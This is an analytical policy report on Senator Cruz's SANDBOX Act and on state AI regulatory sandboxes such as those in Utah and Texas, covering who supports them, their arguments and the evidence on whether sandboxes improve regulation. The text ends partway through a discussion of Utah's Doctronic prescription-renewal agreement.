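# Why free-market think tanks and tech industry groups champion AI regulatory sandboxes

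## What is an AI regulatory sandbox, and who is asking for one?

An AI regulatory sandbox is a government programme that lets a firm try an AI product for a limited time under relaxed rules and official supervision. The firm names the rules that hinder it, officials agree to suspend some of them, and the firm reports the results. In the United States the idea appeals most to free-market think tanks, small-government advocacy groups and technology trade associations. They have promoted it to state legislatures for years, and since September 2025 they have also had a federal bill to support, Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act.

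### From fintech to AI

The model comes from the UK, where the Financial Conduct Authority opened a sandbox in 2016 for fintech firms, which sell financial services through new technology. More than fifty countries have since tried the approach in finance. American states also copied it. Arizona passed its version in 2018 and Wyoming followed in 2019, according to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026), a newsletter on state and federal AI policy. Cruz's announcement, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*, dates both to 2019. Utah started a sandbox for legal services in 2020, opened one to every industry in 2021, and added one specifically for AI in 2024.

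People use "sandbox" for two rather different arrangements. Some sandboxes waive rules, so that a firm can lawfully do something the government would otherwise forbid. The American campaign is for this kind. Other sandboxes mainly help firms comply. The EU's AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes, but a firm that enters one is still bound by the Act. A regulator supervises the tests and explains how the rules apply, and a firm that follows this guidance in good faith avoids administrative fines.

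In practice the two overlap a little. Empey (2025), who handles state government affairs for the Libertas Institute, a free-market think tank in Utah, told Kansas legislators that some companies approach a waiver sandbox and learn that they don't need it because their product is already legal.

Manatt's *Testing the Future of AI* makes a different distinction. It defines a sandbox as a test in a controlled environment, and a "regulatory relief" programme as one that lets a firm operate in the real world with some rules waived. By those definitions, the Texas sandbox and the one in Cruz's bill are both relief programmes. The distinction matters because "sandbox" suggests a sealed-off space, but these programmes involve real customers.

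### How the SANDBOX Act would work

Cruz, a Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the bill as S. 2750 on 10 September 2025. *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* (2025), in AGORA's online collection of AI laws, reproduces the full text. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) would run the programme and have a year from enactment to set it up.

A firm applies to OSTP's director, listing each rule it wants waived or modified, why, and for how long. It must describe at least one benefit, but any of five kinds qualifies, including greater efficiency in its own business. It must also explain why the benefits outweigh the foreseeable risks of harm to health and safety, economic damage, and unfair or deceptive trade practices. "Economic damage" here means only tangible physical harm to a consumer's property or assets, so a wrongly refused loan probably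 wouldn't count.

The director sends the application within 14 days to every agency whose rules it concerns. Each agency decides only on its own rules, so a firm may get only part of what it asked for. The agency has 90 days to decide, with one possible 30-day extension. If it misses the deadline, the director may presume that it has no objection. An agency that refuses must explain in writing how the waiver could cause harm, how likely that harm is, and why no amended version would be acceptable. If the agency instead recommends changes, the firm gets 60 days to revise its application and a faster second review.

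A firm that an agency turns down can appeal to the OSTP director, who decides within 60 days whether the firm has answered the agency's concerns. If the director thinks it has, the waiver goes ahead over the agency's objection. Kraus (2026), in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*, pointed out that the director can also file applications, creating waivers that any firm may later apply to use. If an agency rejects one of these applications, the director can appeal and also rules on the appeal.

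A waiver takes effect only after the firm signs a written agreement with the director and the agency. The agreement names the waived rules and the steps the firm will take to address the risks the agency identified. The firm must then report within 72 hours any incident that harms a consumer's health or safety, causes economic damage or amounts to an unfair or deceptive practice. It must tell the public that it is taking part in the programme and that customers can still sue. It must also file progress reports near the start, after the halfway mark and before the end of its term. If it breaks the agreement, it has at least 30 days to fix the breach before the director may revoke the waiver.

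Under the bill, a waiver lasts two years and a firm may renew it up to four times for two years each, for a maximum of ten years. Some published accounts give the maximum as twelve, but that is the lifespan of the whole programme, counted from the day OSTP establishes it. A firm that joins after the second year would therefore presumably reach the programme's end before using its full ten years. The director must grant a renewal unless circumstances have materially changed or the firm has broken its agreement and can't fix the breach.

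The last step would turn temporary waivers into permanent changes. Every year, soon after 1 May, the director would send Congress a "special message" recommending rules to repeal or amend because firms have operated safely without them. The director would also list every rule waived, every request denied, and any other rule that he or she thinks Congress should repeal "for any reason". That last category fits poorly with the idea of learning from supervised trials.

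Members of Congress can then introduce a joint resolution to carry out some or all of the recommendations. A committee has ten legislative days to act on it before losing control of it, and the House debates it for no more than two hours. Kraus describes this as a route that needs only simple majorities, with no filibuster, but the legislative text doesn't seem to guarantee that. It forbids debate on the Senate's motion to take up the resolution but sets no limit on Senate debate over the resolution itself. The Congressional Review Act, the 1996 law that lets Congress strike down recent regulations by a fast vote, caps the comparable debate at ten hours. Without a similar cap, a minority might still be able to filibuster the resolution.

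### What the bill can and cannot waive

The programme would cover nearly every rule that a federal agency has issued, including rules that Congress expressly ordered an agency to write. It would also cover guidance documents, bulletins and published answers to frequently asked questions. A rule need not mention AI to be covered, as long as the firm's product or production method uses AI.

A waiver under the bill cannot set aside federal statutes or state laws. The bill therefore does not preempt (override) state law; preemption is a separate part of Cruz's wider AI agenda. Consumers can still use any existing private right of action, which lets them sue without waiting for a regulator, to seek compensation for actual losses or a court order. Criminal liability also remains, except for offences the waiver names.

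A sandbox waiver could suspend a regulation but not the statute behind it. Kraus mentions that the US Chamber of Commerce asked OSTP to relax the requirement that lenders explain why they turned an applicant down, since some AI models are hard to interpret. Even if a waiver suspended that regulation, the lender would still owe an explanation, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself entitles rejected applicants to a statement of reasons. Manatt says a firm could also ask for an exemption from the Food and Drug Administration's approval requirements. Those also rest partly on statute, and it is unclear how much a waiver would help the maker of an AI medical device.

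### Who supports it

The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz's AI Framework* has 25 names. Sorted roughly by type, they look like this:

| Type | Organisations |
|---|---|
| Think tanks (2) | Abundance Institute, Libertas Institute |
| Advocacy groups (6) | Alliance for the Future, Americans for Prosperity, Americans for Tax Reform, Bull Moose Project, Independent Women, Taxpayers Protection Alliance |
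| Trade associations and industry coalitions (10) | AI Innovation Council, AI Integrators Council, American Innovators Network, Coalition for Health AI, INCOMPAS, Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), NetChoice, Software & Information Industry Association, TechNet, US Chamber of Commerce |
| Companies (6) | Andreessen Horowitz, Arm, Dell Technologies, Meta, Microsoft, Moveworks |
| Universities (1) | Carnegie Mellon University |

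Industry dominates the list, which includes only two think tanks, fewer than one might expect given how much think tanks have written in favour of sandboxes. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, praised the bill in its own commentary but is not on the list. The American Enterprise Institute and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) are also absent. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, is easily confused with ITI, the trade association that did sign up.

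A group's place on the list also does not necessarily show that it supports a sandbox, because the Senate Commerce Committee was collecting support for both the bill and Cruz's broader "framework" of AI principles, and some supporters addressed only the framework. The committee's *WTAS* (short for "what they are saying") prints statements from 21 of the 25 supporters. The excerpts from Americans for Prosperity, TechNet, the AI Innovation Council and the American Innovators Network do not mention a sandbox. Moveworks, which sells AI software to businesses, praised the bill for easing government procurement, but the bill has no provisions on procurement.

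Think tanks and anti-tax groups gave the bill the warmest welcome. The Abundance Institute liked the way it "flips the burden onto regulators", and Americans for Tax Reform looked forward to a list of "every dumb rule standing in the way". Some of the biggest industry names were much more cautious. Microsoft thanked Cruz for his leadership and said it looked forward to working with the committee on the bill and other AI legislation. The US Chamber of Commerce welcomed Cruz's recognition of the value sandboxes "can offer", then turned to the merits of a "well-designed national framework". The Business Software Alliance, a trade association that the committee quoted but did not list, said sandboxes "can be valuable tools" and credited Cruz with speeding up consideration of their value. None of the three explicitly said that Congress should pass the bill. Meta came closer, praising the proposal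 for a scope broad enough to cover many kinds of business and research.

### The campaign in the states

The federal bill followed years of work in the states, and Utah was the testing ground. Its AI Policy Act of 2024 created an Office of AI Policy inside the state's commerce department. The office can sign regulatory mitigation agreements, Utah's name for contracts that relieve a firm of specified state rules. According to ETO's *Exploring State AI Governance in AGORA #2*, each agreement sets the number and type of users, the area where the firm may operate, the technical safeguards and the waived rules. It lasts 12 months and can be extended once for another 12, and the office can remove a firm at any time. The best-known participant is Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions.

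Texas followed in 2025 with the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. A firm can stay in its programme longer, for up to three years, again with a possible extension. During that time, neither the attorney general nor a state agency can pursue the firm for breaking a waived law. In return, the firm files quarterly reports on the system's performance, its risk controls and consumer feedback. As of July 2026, Manatt Health knew of no public sign that anyone had used the programme.

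Advocates elsewhere can start from model bills that the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) writes for conservative state legislators. ALEC offers a Universal Regulatory Sandbox Act for all industries and a Targeted Regulatory Sandbox Act for chosen ones. In August 2024 it added a Model State Artificial Intelligence Act, under which, as the Cato Institute noted, firms would apply for "regulatory mitigation agreements" limited in duration, scope and number of users. The term comes from Utah's law, which passed some months earlier, so ALEC seems to have drawn on that law for its model bill.

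Libertas does much of the travelling to promote sandboxes. Empey's pitch to the Kansas House commerce committee on 10 February 2025 was typical, and it dealt with sandboxes in general and hardly mentioned AI. Empey gave the example of someone who wants to sell drone insurance to people who fly only a couple of times a year, when the rules are written for a standard six-month policy. Under a sandbox, the state would waive those rules for a trial of about two years, count the customers and complaints, and send recommendations to the legislature. Firms that acted in bad faith would lose their place, and customers could still sue. By Empey's count, fifteen states were then running sandboxes of some kind, four of them open to all industries, with around thirty participants in total. That is about two firms per state, though Empey added that many of the programmes were very new. Kansas enacted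 its own general sandbox that July.

The *AI Policy Reform Playbook* from Americans for Prosperity, the advocacy group that Charles and David Koch founded, tells state lawmakers that new AI regulation is unnecessary for now. It recommends ALEC's two sandbox bills alongside a "right to compute", a ban on discriminatory AI taxes, and an Idaho bill that would stop state and local governments from restricting AI development. Its list of states with sandboxes includes Hawaii and Nevada, whose fintech programmes had already expired, according to Empey.

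Manatt Health counted seven states that introduced AI sandbox or relief bills in the first half of 2026, and one, Connecticut, that passed one. Its Democratic governor, Ned Lamont, signed Senate Bill 5 on 27 May, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill 5 and the New Compliance Frontier for AI in Connecticut* (2026). The law requires the state's economic development commissioner to produce a plan for a sandbox by January 2028, and to study whether several states could recognise each other's participants, but it doesn't create the sandbox itself. It also sets new requirements for companion chatbots and protects whistleblowers at frontier AI developers, so sandbox measures can evidently pass alongside rules that free-market groups would not choose.

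Idaho and Iowa considered more ambitious bills, which would have created two-year provisional licences for AI systems that practise medicine with varying degrees of autonomy. Both were based on a model bill from the Cicero Institute, another think tank, and neither passed before the legislatures adjourned. As of July 2026, Delaware's AI commission was still drafting its sandbox legislation, though some lists, including ETO's, already count Delaware as a sandbox state.

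### Where the bill stands in Congress

The SANDBOX Act has made little progress in Congress despite White House support for sandboxes. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had called for them, and OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, told Cruz at a hearing on the day the bill was introduced that he would support the approach, as Hendrix and Lennett (2025) reported in *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes SANDBOX Act to Waive Federal Regulations*. But as of June 2026, the American Institute of Physics' page on the bill, *Strengthening Artificial intelligence Normalization and Diffusion By Oversight and eXperimentation (SANDBOX) Act* (2025), showed no action after its introduction and no cosponsors from either party. Although Cruz sets his committee's agenda, the bill was not among the ten scheduled for votes on 16 September in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Executive Session 25* (2026).

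Opponents still took the SANDBOX Act seriously enough to attack it that month. In *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, called the bill a mechanism for broad deregulation. Meanwhile, a separate sandbox plan, for "AI Innovation Labs", had appeared in the CLARITY Act, a cryptocurrency bill.

Democrats won the House in the midterms and took the Senate 56 to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The SANDBOX Act will expire when the session ends in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it in the few weeks left. Cruz could reintroduce it, but he would be in the minority and no longer chair the committee.

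## Why do these groups want waivers for AI firms?

Supporters of waivers start with existing laws, whereas most arguments about AI policy concern new ones. A company that wants to sell a diagnostic tool or a driverless truck faces regulations that agencies wrote for doctors and drivers, often decades ago. The fullest version of this argument is in the R Street Institute's *The Cruz AI Policy Framework & SANDBOX Act*, a commentary on the bill's launch.

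### Rules that nobody updates

R Street complains that agencies write rules and then forget them, so the rules pile up as technology changes, and new services in health care, transport and finance face requirements that no longer do much good. Americans for Prosperity (2025) told OSTP much the same. *Putting Our AI Regulations to the Test* (Loesel, 2025), written for the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, also makes this argument.

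R Street's main evidence is a 2017 survey by the consulting firm Deloitte, which found that 68 percent of federal regulations had never been updated and another 17 percent only once. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because you can't tell whether a rule is obsolete without looking at what it requires. A rule may go unrevised because it still works. For example, a limit on a car's stopping distance needn't change just because software now applies the brakes. The count presumably also includes rules that were only a year or two old in 2017, and many that have nothing to do with AI.

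The International Center for Law & Economics' *ICLE Comments to OSTP on AI Regulatory Reform* goes through some of the rules. Pilots must carry a certificate and pass a medical examination, which makes no sense for software. A federal brake standard requires a foot control. In January 2018 General Motors asked for exemptions for a self-driving car, and the regulator took 15 months to seek public comment on the petition. GM withdrew it in 2020 without having received a decision. In medicine, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) traditionally approves a fixed design, so a diagnostic program that improves with use could need a new review for each improvement. The FDA has partly addressed this itself through final guidance, issued in December 2024, that lets manufacturers describe planned changes in advance.

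These examples show that some rules fit AI badly, but not that the rules should be repealed. The International Center for Law & Economics would keep the safety requirements but base them on performance, requiring proof that a car can hold its lane and avoid obstacles whether a person or software is driving. Kraus makes a similar point about the SANDBOX Act. Self-driving cars arguably need new standards, but the bill lets Congress either amend or repeal a rule, and nothing in it favours amendment.

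### Trial and error first

The complaint about old rules reflects a more general principle, that governments should learn from experience before they regulate. The International Center for Law & Economics puts this in terms of "option value". A regulator that waits can still write a better rule later, while acting early imposes costs that may be hard to undo.

The centre's favourite precedent is commercial spaceflight. In 2004 Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration from writing detailed safety rules for space tourism unless a serious incident occurred. The agency still licensed launches and investigated accidents, and operators had to warn passengers of the risks in writing and get their consent. The centre credits this approach with helping to build an industry of reusable rockets and private space stations.

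Congress's ban on most passenger safety rules for commercial spaceflight is a good example of delaying regulation while still taking some action, but the comparison with AI is imperfect. Space tourists choose to fly and sign a form, whereas a patient or loan applicant may not know that AI is involved. Congress has extended the ban several times, so the waiting period has lasted far longer than Congress first intended. Waiting does little harm only if the mistakes made in the meantime are small or reversible, which is more likely for an app that schedules appointments than for one that prescribes drugs.

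Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, argues in The Regulatory Review's *How Congress Can Rescue AI Innovation from a 50-State Maze* that a sandbox formalises the trial and error by which America has usually governed new technology. He contrasts this with states that want "no trials until there are no errors". TechFreedom's *On AI Regulation, FCC, FTC Must Stay Within Statutory Authority* likewise calls for a federal sandbox in which regulators gather real-world data and consumer protection law stays in force.

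Many of the people who want waivers also argue that existing law is good enough to deal with AI's harms. Thierer (2025), in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, quotes Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI): "the best AI law may be one that already exists". Thierer is a senior fellow at R Street, which also wants existing rules waived. The two positions are consistent if general laws against fraud, discrimination and unsafe products stay in force and only detailed rules about how to do a job are waived. People on both sides of the debate seem to find that distinction sensible, but the SANDBOX Act doesn't make it, since a firm could ask for relief from almost any agency rule.

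Rinehart's line is about existing law and is not an AEI position on sandboxes. The International Center for Law & Economics cites ITIF's 2022 estimate that a patchwork of state privacy laws could cost firms more than $1 trillion over ten years, but that is an argument about state laws, not an ITIF position on sandboxes. Neither think tank is on Cruz's list, but that doesn't show that either opposes the bill.

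### From a waiver to a repeal

The Abundance Institute, a Utah-based non-profit that promotes new technology, wanted a federal sandbox before Cruz introduced his bill. In March 2025 two of its staff, writing in their own names, proposed one to the White House in a submission on the planned AI Action Plan. *Comment on Request for Information* (Chilson and Smith, 2025) described an interagency programme that would admit and monitor firms, help them negotiate temporary agreements with regulators, and recommend changes in the law. Chilson repeated the idea in testimony on 1 April, published in the House Oversight Committee's *America's AI Moonshot* (2025). Chilson said Congress should build on Utah's success, and gave the example of the state's first agreement, with ElizaChat, a mental wellness app for teenagers.

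The institute sees the SANDBOX Act as derived from that programme. Its chief executive, Chris Koopman, told Deseret News (2026) that the bill was "definitely a Utah model". *AI: What's at Stake*, a presentation to Montana legislators (Barkley, 2025), lists the bill among policies to follow.

But the bill goes further than Chilson and Smith did. Their sandbox office would act as a "pro-innovation advocate" when firms negotiated with agencies, but they didn't propose letting it overrule an agency. They also expected the office to recommend new laws where a trial revealed "gaps in legal protections", while the bill's annual message to Congress covers rules to repeal or amend.

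In endorsing the bill, the institute said it "flips the burden onto regulators and creates real pathways for permanent reforms". The bill would shift only part of the burden. GM had to persuade its regulator, which could take its time. Under the bill, a firm would still have to make a case, but an agency that wanted to refuse would have to explain the likely harm in writing. An agency that missed its deadline could lose its say in the decision, so inaction could lead to approval. This would be a real gain for firms stuck in a queue, but the bill would also depend heavily on agencies' ability to judge an unfamiliar product in about three months. TechNet (2025), a trade association that supports the sandbox, told OSTP that many agencies lack the expertise to assess complex AI systems and that regulators who don't understand a technology tend towards "prohibition or inaction".

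Americans for Tax Reform is more interested in the second half, the permanent reforms. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Industry Leaders, Policy Experts Back Chairman Cruz's AI Policy Framework*, it hopes for a list of "every dumb rule" and says, "It's like rescissions for regulations." A rescission is a president's request that Congress cancel spending it has already approved. In *Senator Cruz Leads on AI*, Erwin, of its affiliate Digital Liberty, similarly called the procedure "a sort of reverse CRA", after the Congressional Review Act, and praised the bill as a way to speed up the repeal of rules written for older technology.

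For these groups, the temporary waiver is mostly a route to permanent deregulation. R Street also wants old rules gone, but it describes the process more like an experiment. It quotes the law professor Phil Weiser, later Colorado's attorney general, who wanted legislatures to see new regulatory approaches in practice before deciding "whether to embrace, revise, reject, or merely tolerate them". A real experiment has to allow for keeping the old rule, and a plan to list dumb rules seems to leave little room for that.

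### What industry wants relaxed

In September 2025 the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP, 2025) asked the public to name federal rules that "unnecessarily hinder" AI. The replies, due by 27 October, give a fair idea of which waivers firms might seek, but not a balanced picture of the rules, because OSTP asked for complaints. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, told OSTP to withdraw the request and look at how AI was harming people.

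Some complaints concern 2011 guidance that tells banks how to test and document the quantitative models they rely on. On behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, Richards (2025) objected that the guidance treats all models alike and requires extensive paperwork even for low-risk AI tools. The Chamber wants exceptions or legal protection for the lower-risk ones. Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives, went further and, according to Kraus, urged the Federal Reserve to ensure that the guidance doesn't apply to generative AI at all. The Chamber's position is easier to defend, since a bank could seriously harm itself by relying on a generative model that nobody had checked.

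In transport, both the Chamber and TechNet want regulators to drop requirements for manual controls in vehicles that need no human driver. TechNet gives the best example, a rule that when a truck stops on a highway, someone must put out warning devices in three places within ten minutes. A driverless truck has nobody to do this. In 2023 the self-driving companies Aurora and Waymo asked to use flashing beacons on the cab instead, and operators of highly automated trucks have since received a temporary, conditional waiver. The waiver replaces one way of warning other drivers with another, and the results could support a better permanent rule. The regulator granted this waiver without the SANDBOX Act, though TechNet complains that the existing process is slow.

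Other requests have less to do with AI or with experiments. The Chamber wants drug makers to be allowed to supply prescribing information electronically instead of on paper, which may well be sensible but hardly needs an AI sandbox. It also thinks discrimination claims over AI models should require proof of intent. That would be a major change in civil rights policy, and Congress could not learn whether to make it from a two-year trial by one company.

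TechNet comes closest to linking industry's requests with the think tanks' principle. It explicitly supports an OSTP-led programme like Cruz's, which its earlier statement for the committee did not. It also wants agencies to share anonymised results and use them to update rules. Someone who cares chiefly about trial and error should be as keen to publish failures as successes, but a trade association speaks for its members, who mostly want lasting relief from rules that cost them money.

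Supporters often present waivers as help for small firms. Chilson (2025), in *The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape*, cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that established companies often shape regulation to keep competitors out. Chilson adds that even well-meant rules are harder on firms that can't afford large legal departments. The American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, makes a similar argument on behalf of "Little Tech".

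The argument that rules protect incumbents has merit, but it also applies to sandboxes. To get and keep a waiver, a firm must apply, assess risks, negotiate an agreement and report regularly, all of which is easier for Meta than for a company of six people. Much of the relief that the Chamber and TechNet requested would go first to banks, drug makers and vehicle companies, although the Chamber says the bank guidance also deters partnerships with fintech start-ups. If the worry is that rules protect incumbents, repealing a bad rule for everyone is a better remedy than excusing one firm from it.

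### Competition with China

Cruz's most prominent argument is that America must stay ahead of China. In an op-ed supporting the bill, he warned of "a global order where freedom is eclipsed by state-run surveillance and coercion". R Street agrees. It also contrasts America's "try-first" approach with Europe's heavier regulation, which it blames for the weakness of European technology companies.

Kraus, writing in Lawfare, replied that many of Cruz's arguments, including this one, support deregulating AI in general rather than sandboxes in particular. If the aim is to remove obstacles, Congress could repeal the rules without trials, reports or waivers. Kraus added that competing with China doesn't always mean fewer rules, citing the CHIPS Act, a complicated law that subsidises American chipmaking, and a proposed requirement that advanced chips carry location tracking to help enforce export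 controls. Kraus also argued that the EU's major technology laws can't fully explain why Europe fell behind, because most of them came after American companies were already dominant.

A better argument linking China to sandboxes concerns adoption. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Learning from Utah's AI Regulatory Sandbox* (2026) argues that a technical lead matters to the economy only if AI reaches real-world uses. AI agents can already build whole software projects, it says, but only because few rules govern software development. If that's right, American firms stand to lose time deploying AI in hospitals, on roads and in banks, and waivers could help there. The argument still needs evidence that regulation is the main obstacle in those settings, rather than cost, liability or prospective users' caution.

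### How sandboxes fit with preemption

For several of these groups, sandboxes matter less than preemption, which means overriding state AI laws with federal law. Erwin called it "arguably the most critical priority" in Cruz's framework. The day after recommending federal sandboxes to one House subcommittee, Chilson gave another a list of six ways to promote competition in AI that began with preemption and didn't include sandboxes. The Chamber and TechNet also asked OSTP for preemption, and TechNet wanted a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models, the most advanced AI systems, until federal standards exist.

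A waiver under the SANDBOX Act would leave state law in force, so people on both sides seem to be wrong when they sometimes suggest that the bill would itself limit state regulation. Alliance for the Future, a supporter, said that the bill "helps avoid a patchwork of state laws". The AI Now Institute's *Reject Federal Sandbox and Civil Immunity Bills* attacks it as one of the bills that "function as a moratorium" on state regulation. The bill does encourage cooperation with the states. Tech Policy Press's *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes Program to Waive Federal Regulations* notes that it provides for joint applications from firms that want relief from both federal and state rules.

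Thierer would divide AI regulation between Congress and the states. In September 2025 Thierer (2025), in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, asked Congress to override state rules on frontier models and state requirements for AI bias audits. States would keep their general consumer protection and discrimination laws, and could run sandboxes "in sectors that are already regulated". Under this plan, one can praise Utah for experimenting and ask Congress to stop California from doing the same without directly contradicting oneself. A state could still waive its own medical licensing rules for an AI product, even if it could no longer regulate how a company in another state trains a model.

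Thierer treats the two kinds of experiment differently because a large state's rules affect people in other states. When Utah waives a rule, the effects stay mostly in Utah, but if California regulates a model, the developer may have to change it for everyone. Frazier cites Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, who argues that training a frontier model is so expensive that no lab could do it twice to satisfy two standards. This argument is persuasive about training but less so about how employers or hospitals use AI within a state, where a firm can often follow local rules without changing its product elsewhere. A state that tries a stricter rule for these uses is also running an experiment, and preempting the rule would prevent it from producing evidence that people who believe in trial and error should want.

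Thierer has proposed a "learning period," a broad moratorium in which Congress would block certain new AI rules at every level of government. The proposal uses the language of sandboxes but lacks their supervision, since a moratorium doesn't by itself require any firm to report what happened. It could also block laws that sandbox supporters like. For example, Barkley's list of state policies to follow includes Utah's regulation of AI therapy as well as its sandbox law.

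To connect the two aims, Frazier suggests that Congress could create a legal safe harbour for labs that join a federal sandbox or a qualifying state sandbox, so that other states' laws could not block the trial. Companies tend to design their products around the strictest state, so without this protection a waiver in Utah or Texas may be of little use to a lab that still has to satisfy California and New York. Frazier's alternative is a temporary moratorium on certain state laws.

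The safe harbour is the more attractive of the two, because a firm would get relief from state law only by accepting supervision. But much would depend on the qualifications, which Frazier doesn't spell out. If they were loose, a lab could join the most lenient state sandbox and use its membership to avoid the laws of the other forty-nine states. Officials in Utah would in effect set the rules for people in California, and supporters of preemption now make the same complaint about California's lawmakers.

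## Do sandboxes help regulators learn?

Supporters say officials can relax a rule for one firm, watch what happens, and use what they learn to improve the rule for everyone. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls sandboxes "policy experimentation laboratories" for this reason. If the rule never changes for other firms, the waiver helps only the firm that received it, even if the trial went well.

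This can go wrong at every step. Firms may not apply, or those that do may be unusual. The regulator may depend on the firm's own reports, measure the wrong thing, or run a trial too small to reveal a rare harm. Even good evidence may not change the rule, because the people who run a sandbox usually can't rewrite it. Utah's AI office can adjust how a rule applies to one company, but only the legislature or the responsible agency can change the rule itself, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

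### What regulators say about their own programmes

Cato's main evidence comes from the World Bank's *Global Experiences from Regulatory Sandboxes* (2020). Cato reports that 88 percent of regulators said sandboxes had attracted innovators, and 55 percent said sandboxes had lowered barriers to entry. Half of the agencies running sandboxes said they had revised rules because of evidence from them.

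Cato doesn't say how many regulators answered. The percentages may come from a survey that the World Bank ran in early 2019 with CGAP, an organisation that works on financial services for the poor. *Regulatory Sandbox Global Survey* (2019) reports that 31 of the 62 financial regulators they approached replied. Only 23 of those had sandboxes, according to CGAP's *Do Regulatory Sandboxes Impact Financial Inclusion?* If Cato's figures come from this survey, "50 percent" means about a dozen agencies.

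These regulators were also judging their own programmes, which were often very new. The World Bank (2020) calculated that about 56 percent of fintech sandboxes dated from 2018 or 2019, and another fifth from the first half of 2020. Only the 50 percent figure bears directly on the claim, because attracting innovators isn't the same as learning from them. That figure doesn't show whether the revisions mattered, or whether the agencies would have made them anyway. Only 52 percent of the surveyed regulators with sandboxes waived full licensing requirements, so some of the lessons may have come from programmes that mostly gave advice.

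CGAP drew a more modest conclusion than Cato. Its *Running a Sandbox May Cost Over $1M, Survey Shows* (2019) found it "not entirely clear that sandboxes drive transformational change", but cited evidence that they helped with monitoring and "incremental change". That seems about right. Small improvements to rules are worth having, but a regulator might find cheaper ways to get them.

### Empty sandboxes in the states

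Many American sandboxes have had no participants for regulators to learn from. Nabil (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Sandboxes*, counted at least 11 states that had set up sandboxes for fintech and other fields. By November 2021 only three of the state fintech programmes had admitted any firms, with 16 in Hawaii, 11 in Arizona and one in West Virginia. Hong Kong's main fintech sandbox had 223 and Britain's had 150. Nabil works for the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, a small-government think tank, and favours sandboxes, so the count is unlikely to be biased against them.

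The exception was Utah's sandbox for legal services, which the state's supreme court opened in August 2020. It let firms not owned by lawyers offer services such as filling in marriage and immigration forms. It took in 31 participants within about a year, more than all the state fintech sandboxes combined, and later reached 51. Nabil (2025), in *Why the United States Needs Better-Designed AI Sandboxes*, attributes the turnout to clear eligibility rules and sustained attention from regulators. Another likely reason is that states decide who may practise law, so Utah could waive the rule that had kept these firms out. A fintech firm with a state waiver may still have to satisfy several federal regulators.

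Nabil cautions that more participants don't necessarily mean more learning, since a regulator might learn more from a few well-chosen firms. Cato's American examples show participation but not necessarily learning. In Arizona, a start-up called Velex tested AI that assesses borrowers by their cash flow instead of their credit score. In Utah, Rasa tested software that helps people clear their criminal records. Cato doesn't name a rule that either state changed as a result.

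Politics can also cut the learning short. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened two federal sandboxes in 2019, which Nabil thinks were designed more to reassure individual firms than to inform new rules. The Biden administration closed one in 2022, and in 2025 the Trump administration announced plans to reopen it.

### Ten years of evidence

In *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), Allen, a law professor at American University and a longstanding critic of the model, reviewed the first decade of fintech sandboxes. Allen found evidence that sandboxes help the firms that join them. For example, economists at the Bank for International Settlements concluded that Britain's sandbox helped young firms raise capital. They couldn't rule out that investors simply treated admission as a stamp of approval, and they warned that the result didn't prove a benefit to the public. Allen found that the research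 "tells us nothing" about whether sandboxes had improved regulation.

Regulators may still have learned something, since researchers probably studied funding and patents partly because those are easy to count. But after ten years and more than fifty countries, one would expect supporters to have many better rules to cite.

Allen also gives reasons to expect disappointing results. Firms volunteer for sandboxes, so regulators learn little about companies that designed their products to comply with the law, or about those that insist the law doesn't apply to them. Officials who have chosen a firm may want it to succeed, and much of what they know about its technology comes from the firm. Allen cites Doug Sarro's research on Canadian regulators, who admitted cryptocurrency trading platforms to a sandbox. The regulators tended to act on risks that resembled familiar ones, or to wait until customers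 had suffered serious harm.

Allen also objects that regulators can learn without waiving any rules. A 2019 report for the UN Secretary-General's adviser on inclusive finance found that regulators didn't need a live trial to settle most of the questions that came up in sandbox tests. This objection is persuasive when the question is how a product works or what the law means, but less so when the law forbids the product altogether. For example, if only a doctor may renew a prescription, regulators can't learn from discussion alone how patients fare when a machine does it.

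Europe can't yet provide much evidence on whether AI sandboxes help regulators learn, which makes Utah's prescription trial unusually important. According to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?*, only one of the EU's 27 member states had a working AI sandbox in May 2026, when negotiators agreed to give the others another year to set one up.

### Doctronic in Utah

Utah signed its agreement with Doctronic in October 2025 and announced it the following January. For 12 months, Doctronic's AI could renew prescriptions for 192 drugs that treat conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. A patient proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national prescription network, and asks the patient about side effects, other medicines and changes in health. It then either sends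 the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the patient to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

The AI office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which all parties signed despite its title, sets out what the state waived. The Division of Professional Licensing promised not to pursue Doctronic for unlicensed practice when its AI renews a prescription. It also relaxed parts of the telehealth rules, including a duty to make medical records available to patients. It promised not to act against doctors merely for putting their names on the AI's renewals, provided they don't deal directly with the patient. The office's FAQ describes the licensing standards for these professionals as "untouched", which seems to conflict with the promise not to enforce some of them.

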